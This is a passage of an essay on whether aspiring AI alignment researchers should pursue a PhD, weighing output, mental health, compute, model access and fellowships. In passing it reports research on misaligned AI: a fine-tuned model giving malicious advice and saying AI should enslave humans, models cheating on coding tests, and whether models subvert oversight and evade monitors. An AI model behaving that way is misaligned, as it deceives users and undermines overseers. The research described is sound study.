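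To make the training data, the team had a commercial model write prompts that would give the target model an attribute, such as a goal or persona, along with questions and answers about that attribute. They recorded the target's activations as it processed each prompt, and trained a second model, the decoder, to answer the questions from those activations. In principle, a researcher can ask such a decoder about a model's goals without having to trust the model's output.

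Other researchers took up the idea within a year. *Activation Oracles* (2025) built directly on it, training decoders on much more varied data and testing them on tasks very different from their training tasks. Anthropic published a version of this work on its alignment blog, presenting LatentQA as an alternative to the company's main approach of trying to work out the mechanisms behind a model's computations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced another Anthropic method for turning activations into text. This method trains one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description, so it doesn't need answers prepared in advance. Anthropic might well have developed it without Pan's paper, but a third-year student was working on a problem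 that a frontier lab considered important.

The LatentQA results are less secure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists as a weakness that a decoder may not generalise well beyond its training. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained model. One failed attempt doesn't show that the findings were wrong, especially since *Activation Oracles* reports training decoders of the same general type. But it suggests that supervision at a leading department doesn't guarantee a release that other people can use.

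Daniel Tan, who began a PhD at University College London (UCL) in September 2022, contributed to two influential findings about what models learn from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Tan was a fellow at MATS, an AI safety training programme, when he worked with Betley and colleagues on *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated questions and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

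In October 2025, at the start of Tan's fourth year, *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) described a simple way to reduce this effect. The researchers added an instruction to the training examples that asked for the unwanted behaviour, then removed it when they tested the model. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the added line "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English but still often used capitals. With the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models learned to write insecure code but showed much less of the broader misalignment. The same line also worked for two other datasets that cause this misalignment.

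Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. They tested this by varying the instruction, and found that a line describing the bad behaviour worked but a similarly worded line that didn't mention it failed. Some results remain unexplained. For example, telling an inoculated model at test time that it writes insecure code can still bring out the broader misalignment.

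The same month, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published essentially the same technique in *Inoculation Prompting*, having tested it on problems such as models that cheat on coding tests. They credited Tan and colleagues with the name. The two lead authors were in Anthropic's fellowship programme, several others were at MATS, and two worked at Anthropic, so a frontier lab was clearly interested in the technique. But the field would probably have had it in October 2025 even if Tan had never started a PhD. The counterfactual value of Tan's paper is therefore smaller than its importance suggests, though independent confirmation and different experiments are still worth something.

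It is also hard to know how much of Tan's work to credit to the degree. None of Tan's six co-authors on the October paper listed UCL as an affiliation, while five listed the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit where Tan was working. In *How I made my career choices*, Tan describes moving from the PhD to MATS, then briefly to leading an independent group, and then to research jobs at nonprofits. Tan calls about a year and a half of trying different roles "super valuable" for finding out which work was a good fit. The university may have been more useful to Tan as a base that left time for these roles than as a source of weekly feedback from a supervisor.

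Some students combine the degree with a job from the start. Xander Davies was on the founding team of the UK AI Security Institute and started a PhD at Oxford in 2024, according to *Xander Davies*, a profile by OATML, his research group there. MATS's profile, also titled *Xander Davies*, describes him as both a PhD student and the leader of the institute's red-teaming group, which attacks the safeguards of frontier models to find weaknesses. For someone in this position, f may be close to one, but few applicants already have such a job.

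These students are among the most successful, and two of them had the same supervisor, so they show that a PhD can produce results before graduation, but not that it typically does. An f of about 0.5 seems reasonable for a capable student in a group that works on safety. For a student whose thesis is unrelated to alignment, f may be close to zero, as one commenter on Gleave's post pointed out.

The timing of the output also matters, because the first years of a degree are the most likely to fall before transformative AI arrives. All the papers above appeared in the second year or later. Suppose a student produces nothing useful for two years and then matches a full-time worker for the remaining three. Their average f over five years is 0.6. With a half-life of three years, they need a break-even multiplier of about 2.2, compared with 1.9 if they had spread the same output evenly. With a half-life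 of 14 years, the multiplier is about 1.1 either way.

### Effects on mental health

Surveys have found high rates of depression and anxiety among PhD students, but people who are struggling may be more likely to answer such surveys or to start a PhD. Two studies of Swedish medical records avoid the first problem and largely solve the second.

*The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2024) followed 20,085 people who started a PhD in Sweden between 2006 and 2017. It compared each student's use of psychiatric medication before and after starting, with people who had a similar master's degree but no PhD as a control group. The two groups had similar rates of use before the PhD. By the fifth year, the students' use was 39.5% higher than in the year before they started, after adjustment for the general trend. It fell after the fifth year, around when most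 finished, but was still elevated seven to ten years after the start.

The 39.5% increase corresponds to 2.5 percentage points, or one additional student in 40 taking medication in a given year. For comparison, the researchers estimated that a parent's sudden death raised medication use by 28%, or 3 percentage points, in the year it happened. The PhD's effect is larger in relative terms and lasts longer, but the peak effect of losing a parent is slightly larger in absolute terms.

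Bergvall and colleagues also tried to rule out other explanations. Graduating from a master's programme had no comparable effect, so the upheaval of leaving university probably isn't responsible. Greater willingness to see a doctor also seems an unlikely explanation, because students' use of most other kinds of medicine rose much less, and hospital admissions for mental disorders rose as well. Only 0.23% of students had such an admission in the year before the PhD, so the estimated rise in admissions is less precise. In the version published in the *Journal of Health Economics*, Bergvall and colleagues (2025) keep the 40% figure, but in the abstract they describe a "relationship" rather than an impact.

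The other study used stricter criteria and found a smaller problem. *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,407 Swedish-born PhD students who started between 2009 and 2011. In a given year, 6.7% of them were diagnosed with or treated for depression, compared with 5.6% of master's graduates who hadn't gone on to a PhD. The whole gap appeared after the students started their PhDs. An earlier meta-analysis of surveys had found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% of PhD students, but Keloharju and colleagues estimated the Swedish rate at only 10.4% even after adjusting for the difference between symptoms and medical records.

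American students may fare worse. Keloharju and colleagues point out that Swedish universities employ their PhD students, who have paid parental leave and the right to change supervisor if a conflict arises. American students often face heavier coursework and less certain funding. Neither study reports separate results for AI students, although Bergvall and colleagues found an increase in every broad field except medicine and health.

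Some students are much more likely than others to start psychiatric medication during the PhD. Among those who took none in the year before the program, women were 1.67 times as likely as men to start, and students who had taken it earlier in their lives were 2.84 times as likely as those who never had. These ratios don't show how much of the risk comes from the PhD itself, because some of the same people would have needed medication in another job.

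Judging by the average figures, the effect on the field's research output is probably modest. If the additional one in 40 students did no research, total output would fall by only 2.5%. Medical records miss people who struggle without seeking help, so the true effect could be several times larger, but even that would change the break-even multiplier very little. The harm to the students themselves is the stronger reason to take these findings seriously. The control group was master's graduates in general, rather than people doing alignment research outside a PhD. Gleave's impression, which he calls anecdotal, is that mental health among independent researchers and at some alignment nonprofits may be as bad as in PhD programmes.

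### Leaving before the end

Students can leave if the degree is making them miserable or if they find that transformative AI is closer than they thought. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by a former student who decided before starting to reassess the choice later and be ready to quit. When they reassessed it, they were unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed in the impact of their work. They left, and think it turned out very well. They say many more students should quit, but that quitting feels like failure and like letting people down.

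As Lawsen pointed out, being able to leave makes starting a PhD less risky. Suppose a student considers half-lives of three and 14 years equally likely, values a whole career equally in both cases, and has an f of 0.5. If they commit to staying for five years, the PhD needs a multiplier of about 1.4. If they instead learn after one year which half-life is correct, and leave for a job if it is three years, the required multiplier falls to about 1.3. Leaving in that case loses them only about 10% of what they would have achieved by taking the job immediately, even if they learned nothing that year. Real evidence about timelines is rarely so clear, but students also learn in the first year whether they like research and whether their supervisor is any good, which may matter more.

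A student who quits after one or two years has spent the least time but also gained the least. They have probably finished much of the coursework and carried out other people's ideas, but have done little of the independent work for which Gleave recommends the degree. A student who quits in the fourth year has had most of that training and gives up mainly the title, which some employers require. Unless the new job lets them lead research, the worst time to leave is probably around the third year, when the student has done most of the preparation but has not had much chance to use it.

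Dropping out also hurts other people. The supervisor loses a colleague they spent years training, possibly in the middle of a project that a grant requires them to finish, and may become warier of safety-minded applicants. One commenter on the essay thought the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good, shouldn't recommend that its researchers drop out. The commenter called a PhD the easiest source of research funding for people who don't already have funding, and noted that students can attend training programmes during the degree.

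A leave of absence can reduce these drawbacks. The web page of Danqi Chen, a computer scientist at Princeton University, lists a PhD student in the research group as "on leave at Anthropic". Where a university allows this, a student can spend a year at a lab, see how AI develops, and decide later whether to return. This is especially useful to someone unsure when transformative AI will arrive, since they give up little to keep the option of a doctorate.

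Dropout figures are a poor measure of how often leaving is a good decision. In Sweden, Bergvall and colleagues counted students as having dropped out if they were inactive for three consecutive semesters without earning a degree. Students who used psychiatric medication were more likely to drop out, by about 50% relative to the average rate. Poor mental health may have made them leave, or a failing project may have both harmed their mental health and made them leave. The dropout rate also combines students who gave up on research with those who left for a better research job, which are opposite outcomes for alignment.

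### Separating the degree from the person

Gleave observes that most research leads at industry labs seem to have PhDs. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* counters the same kind of argument by noting that the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Neither observation shows how much a PhD improves a given person. Competitive applicants have often published research before they start, and admissions committees choose those who seem most likely to succeed. Such people would probably have done well in a research job too. In the exchange about supervisors, the defender of PhDs acknowledged that admissions might explain much of why students with flawed supervisors turned out fine.

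Selection can also make the degree look worse than it is. If labs hire the best students before they finish, as OpenAI did with Burns, those students count as non-graduates in any comparison, even though the PhD taught them some of what they know. Leads without a doctorate are also more visible than people who tried the same route and never became leads.

A better study would compare people who enrolled in a PhD with people who were admitted to the same programmes but took research jobs instead, judging their work five or six years later. Even then, those who declined might have had unusually good offers. Bergvall and colleagues could deal with much of this problem because prescription records cover the same person before and after starting a PhD. There are no such records of research judgement, and most applicants have done too little research for anyone to measure it beforehand. If timelines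 are short, a PhD must make someone two or three times as valuable to be worthwhile. The claim that it does therefore rests mostly on the judgement of people with first-hand experience of PhDs, many of whom benefited from them.

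## How universities limit alignment research, and what they make easier

How much a student produces during a PhD (f in the break-even formula) depends on which projects are possible at a university. If the limits on academic research lower f from 0.5 to 0.25, the break-even multiplier for a five-year PhD rises from 2.1 to 2.6 with a half-life of three years, but only from 1.1 to 1.2 with a half-life of 14 years.

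*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by Jan Wehner, has the fullest list of these limits. Wehner argues that academics have too little computing power for many projects, can't see inside the most advanced models, and often don't know which problems matter most to the companies that build them. Reviewers, grant committees and supervisors also influence what students work on. Wehner thinks most academic papers have no real-world impact, but this is a personal impression based mainly on one German programme.

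### Computing power

Researchers train and run AI models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers, most of them PhD students. For a single project, they could typically use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Some waited two or three days for GPUs to become free, and 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. A machine with eight A100s, a common data-centre GPU, cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

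Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how long it would take to train existing models from scratch on such hardware. Four A100 GPUs would need 18 days for a model with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) and 170 days for one with 6.9 billion. A student who wanted to compare how two datasets affect the larger model would have to train it twice, which would occupy all four GPUs for 340 days.

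Later figures are similar. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers about large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. That number doesn't account for projects researchers gave up because they lacked hardware. It may also be too low, because 46% of the surveyed authors whose papers gave a GPU count said they had used more than the paper reported.

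Meanwhile, companies' models have grown much faster. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train notable AI models doubles about every five months. At that rate, it would increase about 4,000-fold over a five-year PhD. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and the research organisation Epoch AI identified none from academia. The American government's pilot scheme for sharing AI computing resources supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, which helps with ordinary experiments but doesn't close the gap.

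More computing power doesn't reliably make research more influential. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found this for papers at leading language-processing conferences. Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations, and a stronger one for total processing power. Well-equipped groups also tend to be better known, which could partly explain these correlations. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper makes AI safer.

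In the comments on the essay, Wehner called access to computing power a "medium-sized deal". An academic can often show that an idea works on a model with about seven billion parameters, but someone with a larger budget then has to like the idea and try it at scale. Wehner thought computing power mattered less for interpretability, red-teaming, benchmarks and theory, and that university groups could afford to run frontier models or fine-tune them a little. Still, Wehner regularly dropped ideas because the experiments seemed too expensive.

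A rough memory calculation supports this estimate. Each parameter takes up two bytes at the usual precision, so an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) needs 14 gigabytes if it has seven billion parameters and 140 gigabytes if it has 70 billion. Four A100s have up to 320 gigabytes between them, so a student can run either model and record its activations. Standard fine-tuning needs about eight times as much memory. Four A100s have enough for the smaller model, but fine-tuning the larger one would require a method that saves memory by training only a small set of added parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need 25 A100s just to load.

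### Access to models

A student who can't train a frontier model may still be able to study one. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, which draws on earlier papers and interviews with AI researchers, found that a lack of access often limits research, but that the access people need varies greatly by area. For alignment, the main cases are roughly these:

| Research question | What a student needs | Is it possible at a university? |
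|---|---|---|
| How does a model represent truth, goals or personas? | Parameters and activations | Yes, on open-weight models |
| How does fine-tuning on a narrow task change a model's behaviour elsewhere? | The ability to fine-tune | Yes, on open-weight models and some closed ones |
| Can users get around a released model's safeguards? | Paid access and terms that allow the test | Usually |
| How does the choice of pre-training data affect alignment? | Many training runs from scratch | Only for small models |
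| Did a frontier lab's training reward a model for undermining oversight? | Training data, records and earlier versions of the model | No |
| Do a frontier lab's AI agents misbehave inside the company? | Internal logs | No |

The last two questions matter because a lab can use a model internally long before anyone outside sees it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) notes that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, but the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. A student can set up a similar situation with an open-weight model, and several student papers that used such models interested frontier labs. But students can't check whether the result holds for the lab's own model.

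AI companies offer academics free or discounted access, but mostly to models they have already released. According to Research Information's *OpenAI launches free ChatGPT programme for 100,000 researchers*, OpenAI started the programme with 10,000 academics and plans to reach 100,000 by 2027. An account lets a student question a model but not see its activations or training data.

University administration can delay even this access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give researchers accounts, credits or computing time. For eight or nine of them, the public terms didn't make clear that a researcher could start the intended work without further action by their university. Lavinda had received a free 25-seat workspace at an American university whose policy required a review even of free AI tools. She asked the IT department whether her group could use it, and 18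 days later had received only an automatic ticket. One slow reply is weak evidence about other universities. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters over five years, but it matters more to a student who needs to test a new model while the results are still useful to its developer.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with several other organisations.

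OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these groups can see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible, depending on the assessment.

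The two companies have not named any universities as evaluators. That could change before a student who starts in 2027 graduates. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong and who hold no equity in the company, and some academic groups could meet both conditions. For now, a student who wants this kind of access has to get it through another organisation. Such work can fit into a leave of absence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

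OpenAI's evaluators see much less than its employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the company's four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read its internal messages. Nightingale researchers also thought the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A job at a lab is still much better than a PhD for research that depends on seeing how the lab trains and uses its models. It is probably also better than a job at most outside evaluators, though METR's access at Anthropic comes close to an employee's.

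### Knowing which problems matter

Wehner thinks academics also choose worse problems because they are far from the companies. An employee hears about a new safety failure immediately and learns what evidence would persuade the people in charge. Academics often "stare at a wall, invent a problem", convince themselves it is important and spend years on it. Even a student who chooses a real problem may find out only after publishing that a lab solved it a year earlier.

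PhD students can now learn roughly what a lab worries about without working there, which was probably harder in the past. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Apollo has also published its questions: whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. A student could develop better tests for released models, or study detection on open-weight models that write out their reasoning. However, students outside a lab are much less likely to learn which solutions it has already tried and abandoned.

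### Publications and grants

PhD students usually need publications to get a research job, and their supervisors need publications to win grants. Wehner says that many academics respond to a project idea by asking whether it would make a publishable and popular paper. That favours new methods with impressive results over work that might be more useful to a lab, such as a careful report that someone else's method doesn't work. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* warns students against choosing crowded areas and letting standard academic incentives influence them too much. Wehner acknowledges that other organisations have similar pressures, but found academic culture less focused on impact.

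Peer review is also slow and unpredictable. A student may have a good paper rejected several times, or lose months of work because another group publishes the same idea first. But machine learning researchers usually post their papers online before peer review is finished, so rejection delays the student's recognition more than it delays use of the result. The bigger problem is the time students spend revising papers and running experiments that only the reviewers wanted.

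Allen and Taufer report that the National Science Foundation, a major source of American research grants, funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26%. At those rates, a professor would now have to write more than five proposals on average to win one grant, compared with about four before. They suggest that faculty who need grants for promotion may choose fundable topics over the ones they consider most important, but they present this as something to investigate, not an established effect.

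Funding will probably push alignment students toward other AI research rather than out of AI, since much of the new money is going to AI. In March 2026, for example, the US Department of Energy invited proposals for $293 million in grants for research that uses AI in science. A professor who wins such a grant needs students to do that research, and a student who depends on the grant may have to do it even if they applied to study alignment.

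### The supervisor's veto

Students with their own funding still need their supervisor's support. Wehner warns that a student probably won't pursue a good project idea if their supervisor hates it. Gleave is more optimistic. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, he argues that supervisors' incentives are reasonably well aligned with their students', because universities judge professors partly by whether their students publish well and get good research jobs.

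Gleave's argument shows that a supervisor wants the student to have a successful career, but not that the supervisor wants the research to reduce risks from AI. These two goals differ little for much experimental alignment research, since good papers on interpretability or red-teaming can appear at the main conferences. They differ much more for a student who wants to spend two years on a theoretical question that may never lead to a paper.

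A separate objection to alignment PhDs is that academic standards can't measure progress on the core problems of AGI alignment. One commenter argued this in an online discussion about how to fund new alignment researchers. Journals, conferences and professors judge work by the standards of existing fields, and the commenter thought no academic field was aimed at these problems. The commenter suggested that funders tell students explicitly that approval from academics isn't the purpose of the grant.

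The same commenter criticised the Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowship for requiring supervisors to confirm that they will support the student's work on existential safety. The commenter considered the rule reasonable, even necessary, but thought it gave professors an incentive to promise support insincerely to get a funded student. The commenter knew the work of about a dozen professors on the institute's list at least slightly, and guessed that only one or two of them would happily supervise truly exploratory research. Another participant would have recommended three or four people from the list, provided they agreed in advance not to require publications, and thought most of the rest had written nothing to suggest they knew what the core problems were.

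A third participant, a grantmaker, replied that guaranteed funding reduces the pressure on students, and that they can work in AI safety offices in cities such as Berkeley, Boston or London rather than in their departments. The grantmaker also doubted that unconditional funding would be enough for someone without a mentor or a way to get useful feedback.

The objection is a good reason to avoid an ordinary machine learning group for this kind of work. A group in mathematics or philosophy might be better, as two commenters suggested. But if professors can't recognise progress on the core problems, funders and nonprofits may not be able to either, and someone working alone would also lose the frequent feedback that is Gleave's main reason for recommending a PhD. The objection is much weaker for experiments on current models, because reviewers can tell whether a method for detecting deception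 works better than the previous one. A student who expects transformative AI within a few years also has more reason to do such experiments, because AI that arrives that soon would probably resemble today's models.

### Independence from companies

University researchers normally don't need a company's permission to publish. The outside evaluators gave up some of this freedom in exchange for access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A student who finds the same problem through ordinary paid access can publish all the evidence, so others can check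 the finding and build on it.

Students can also criticise a frontier lab without risking a job there. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. NPR reports that they later said they worried the company was retreating from its promise to host outside evaluators. Whatever the reason for the firings, employees who share this worry have more to lose by saying so than PhD students do.

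Universities are also a good place to check ideas that companies have little commercial reason to check. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. Researchers initially credited much of its success to its training objective, and it took about three years for controlled experiments to show that this was an exaggeration. Alignment researchers could easily make similar mistakes about why a safety technique seems to work. Wehner accepts that fundamental research can be valuable even if no company adopts it immediately, because later breakthroughs may depend on it. That benefit takes time, so it counts for more in a plan based on a half-life of 14 years than in one based on three.

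Academic independence also has limits. Of the papers for which Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder, about 29% had corporate funding and 85% had government funding. Companies can also stop providing free credits or change the terms for testing their models. Many PhD students hope to work at a frontier lab after graduation, which may make them reluctant to criticise one.

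## How training programmes, jobs and independent research compare

The break-even multiplier compares a PhD with research work that someone could start immediately, but few 22-year-olds have that option. They first have to get into a training programme, find an employer or raise a grant, and the best-known programmes reject most applicants. The comparison therefore has to include the odds of getting in, how long the funding lasts and what people do afterwards.

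### How a mentored placement works

MATS has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021. Its next programme runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London. Applications closed on 6 September 2026.

Applicants to MATS first submit a general application and choose broad areas, such as empirical research or theory. Those who pass apply to "streams", each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors. In *Summer 2025*, MATS compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Some streams also require a coding assessment, a work test or an interview. One unsuccessful applicant reported spending 22 hours on the process, including 13 on stream applications (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, 2025). The stream led by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has an extra round. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) planned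 to give about 32 candidates a five-week online trial and keep about eight of them for the full programme.

MATS fellows work on their project for 40 hours a week and meet their mentor for at least one hour. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. An hour a week with a mentor is twice the minimum Gleave recommends for PhD students, but over 12 weeks it totals about a tenth of the hours a student would get at that minimum over a five-year PhD.

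The winter 2027 programme pays $6,400 a month, or about $18,000 in total, and covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical projects can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. That budget would rent about 12 A100 GPUs at the 2024 price Khandelwal and colleagues reported for long Amazon reservations. This is three times as many GPUs as the academics in their survey typically had.

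Twelve weeks is often too short to finish a paper. Fellows who stayed on after the spring 2024 MATS programme generally said in interviews with MATS that they had only just built up momentum by the end of the main phase. Extensions then lasted four months, and fellows had to raise their own funding. MATS now offers a funded extension of six to 12 months, and in recent cohorts it has accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied. Someone who takes the longest extension spends about 15 months at MATS, a quarter of the length of a five-year PhD. The extension resembles a PhD more closely than the first 12 weeks do, because mentors usually give less time and fellows work more independently.

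The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot in which Anthropic planned to mentor 10–15 people for six months. It now lasts four months and has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. Fellows receive $3,850 a week, or a little more than $65,000 in total (Rumage, 2026, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*). Anthropic also gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, so a placement costs roughly $125,000, excluding the mentor's time. Fellows don't need a PhD, publications or experience in machine learning, but they do need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

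*How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* puts several other programmes at the same level, including Astra, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship and the CHAI Fellowship. SPAR, which is remote, is easier to enter and accepted about 300 people for one recent round. It pays no stipend, but participants can keep their job or stay in their degree, so a student can find out whether they like research without leaving their course.

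### The odds of getting in

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3% in summer 2025. These figures come from a MATS staff member in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a 2025 online exchange. About 7% of applicants who completed every stage in 2025 got in.

*B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data, gives the most detailed figures, which are for summer 2026. Of 2,203 applicants, 804 reached mentor review, mentors ranked 189, and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Before mentor review, a language model screened the applications and scored the remaining ones against written criteria. For empirical research, research skills made up half of the score and technical execution 35%.

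If decisions were independent, someone who applied to five programmes, each with a 5.7% acceptance rate, would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one offer. The real chance is probably lower for a typical applicant, because programmes tend to choose the same people.

A rejection is fairly weak evidence about someone's ability as a researcher. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an overview of the same analysis, reports that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. In three cohorts, scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. This is partly because MATS has no ratings for the people it turned down, and the people it admitted were probably all fairly good at coding. Still, an applicant who narrowly misses out has little reason to conclude that they couldn't do a PhD.

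PhD admission is also competitive. A commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* put the acceptance rate at Britain's Centres for Doctoral Training at about 10%. But PhD applicants have many more places to try, and even Wehner says that mid-to-high-tier programmes are often easier to get into than safety organisations or frontier labs.

### Who enters training programmes, and where they go

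Many MATS fellows already have doctorates. In a 2024 survey of alumni of the first four MATS programmes, 20% of the 72 respondents had a PhD. Others were partway through one, but the survey report doesn't give a percentage. Among applicants to the four cohorts before summer 2026, 20–28% were at doctoral level, according to *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The figure for summer 2026 is 8%, but the education levels for that cohort add up to 75%, so missing answers may explain much of the drop.

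The only evidence on how many people go on to a PhD is a small survey. MATS ran it about five months after the spring 2024 extension, and 18 of the 36 participants responded. Four were doing a PhD, including some who had started before MATS. Six were doing independent research and three were unemployed. Most had wanted to work at a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did.

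Anthropic's programme has much better results. More than 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on AI safety at the company, and over 65% of all fellows have published work from the placement. But Anthropic chooses the fellows, trains them on its own research problems and then decides whom to hire, so the four-month placement is also a job interview. Equally good fellows would probably be hired at a lower rate from a programme that isn't run by an employer.

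MATS also reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security. An earlier MATS announcement gave the same percentage, but only for people who had finished before 2025. The 2024 survey found a similar share, 78%, made up of 49% of respondents who had a job or internship in alignment and 29% who were doing independent alignment research. But only 46% of alumni answered, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably below 78%, because people with good news are more likely to reply.

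A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has the same weakness. MATS received 123 responses, and according to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part. The employer figures also look unreliable, because they show 94% of the latest cohort working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay used LinkedIn profiles rather than surveys to track 647 people from nine programmes, including 218 from MATS. About 80% still seemed to work in AI safety. However, Clay had no formal definition of a safety job, and people who left the field may be less likely to list a safety fellowship on their profile. Clay also estimated that 4.5% worked at frontier labs but not on safety teams. Some people in AI safety would consider those jobs harmful because they could speed up the development of dangerous AI.

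Clay found that 11% of alumni did another fellowship afterwards, ranging from 7% for MATS to 20% for ERA, a programme based in Cambridge. A commenter thought repeat fellowships were plausibly fine, because some people may need six months of mentorship and income to change careers while others need three.

None of these figures shows what the programmes achieve. MATS chose about one applicant in 18 for summer 2026, and many of those it chose would have found safety work anyway. A better test would compare the 126 people who received offers with the 63 whom mentors ranked but put on the waiting list, excluding anyone later admitted from it. If the two groups had similar careers by 2028, the programme probably added little. The same criticism applies to the success of PhD graduates, but a fellow who gains nothing from MATS loses three months, compared with as many as five years for a PhD student.

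### What employers want

In 2024, MATS published *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, based on interviews with people who led, funded or worked in the field. It described three types of researcher. "Connectors" link theory to new kinds of experiment, "iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and "amplifiers" have enough technical knowledge to manage people and projects. Demand for iterators was strong, and growing organisations also wanted amplifiers.

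More recent evidence supports this. In the 2025 exchange, the MATS staff member wrote that more and more mentors cared mainly about fellows' ability to do research, usually in machine learning, and less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy. MATS was placing most of its alumni as iterators, and demand for amplifiers seemed to be rising as organisations grew. Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that it cares much more about their research ability than their credentials.

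An iterator is roughly what this comparison calls a research contributor, so most openings don't require the main skill that a PhD is supposed to teach. Research leads may still be at least as valuable, because one good lead can direct several contributors, and a team without a lead may never advertise for the contributors it would need. But someone who wants a job in 2027 will find more vacancies for people who can build and run experiments well than for leads.

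Those vacancies may not be open to beginners. The fellows who finished the spring 2024 extension worried that top labs wanted three to five years of experience in software or machine learning engineering. For someone without that experience, an ordinary engineering job at a technology company could be a better first step than a PhD. The job may contribute almost nothing directly to alignment, but it pays a salary and teaches skills that safety teams have said they need.

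### What people learn in a job

Engineers tend to learn execution faster because they get quicker and more frequent feedback. A test shows within minutes whether a program works, and a colleague who knows the codebase can point out a bad design the same day. The team already has tools for running experiments and storing results. In the 2024 extension, by contrast, fellows often had to learn by trial and error, and some wanted more help with basics such as tracking experimental results. Wehner also thinks employees usually check in with a manager more often than PhD students do with a supervisor.

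Training programmes can also develop engineering skills less than an engineering job would. One MATS alumnus, a former machine learning engineer, thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Research at MATS moved faster but required less engineering depth.

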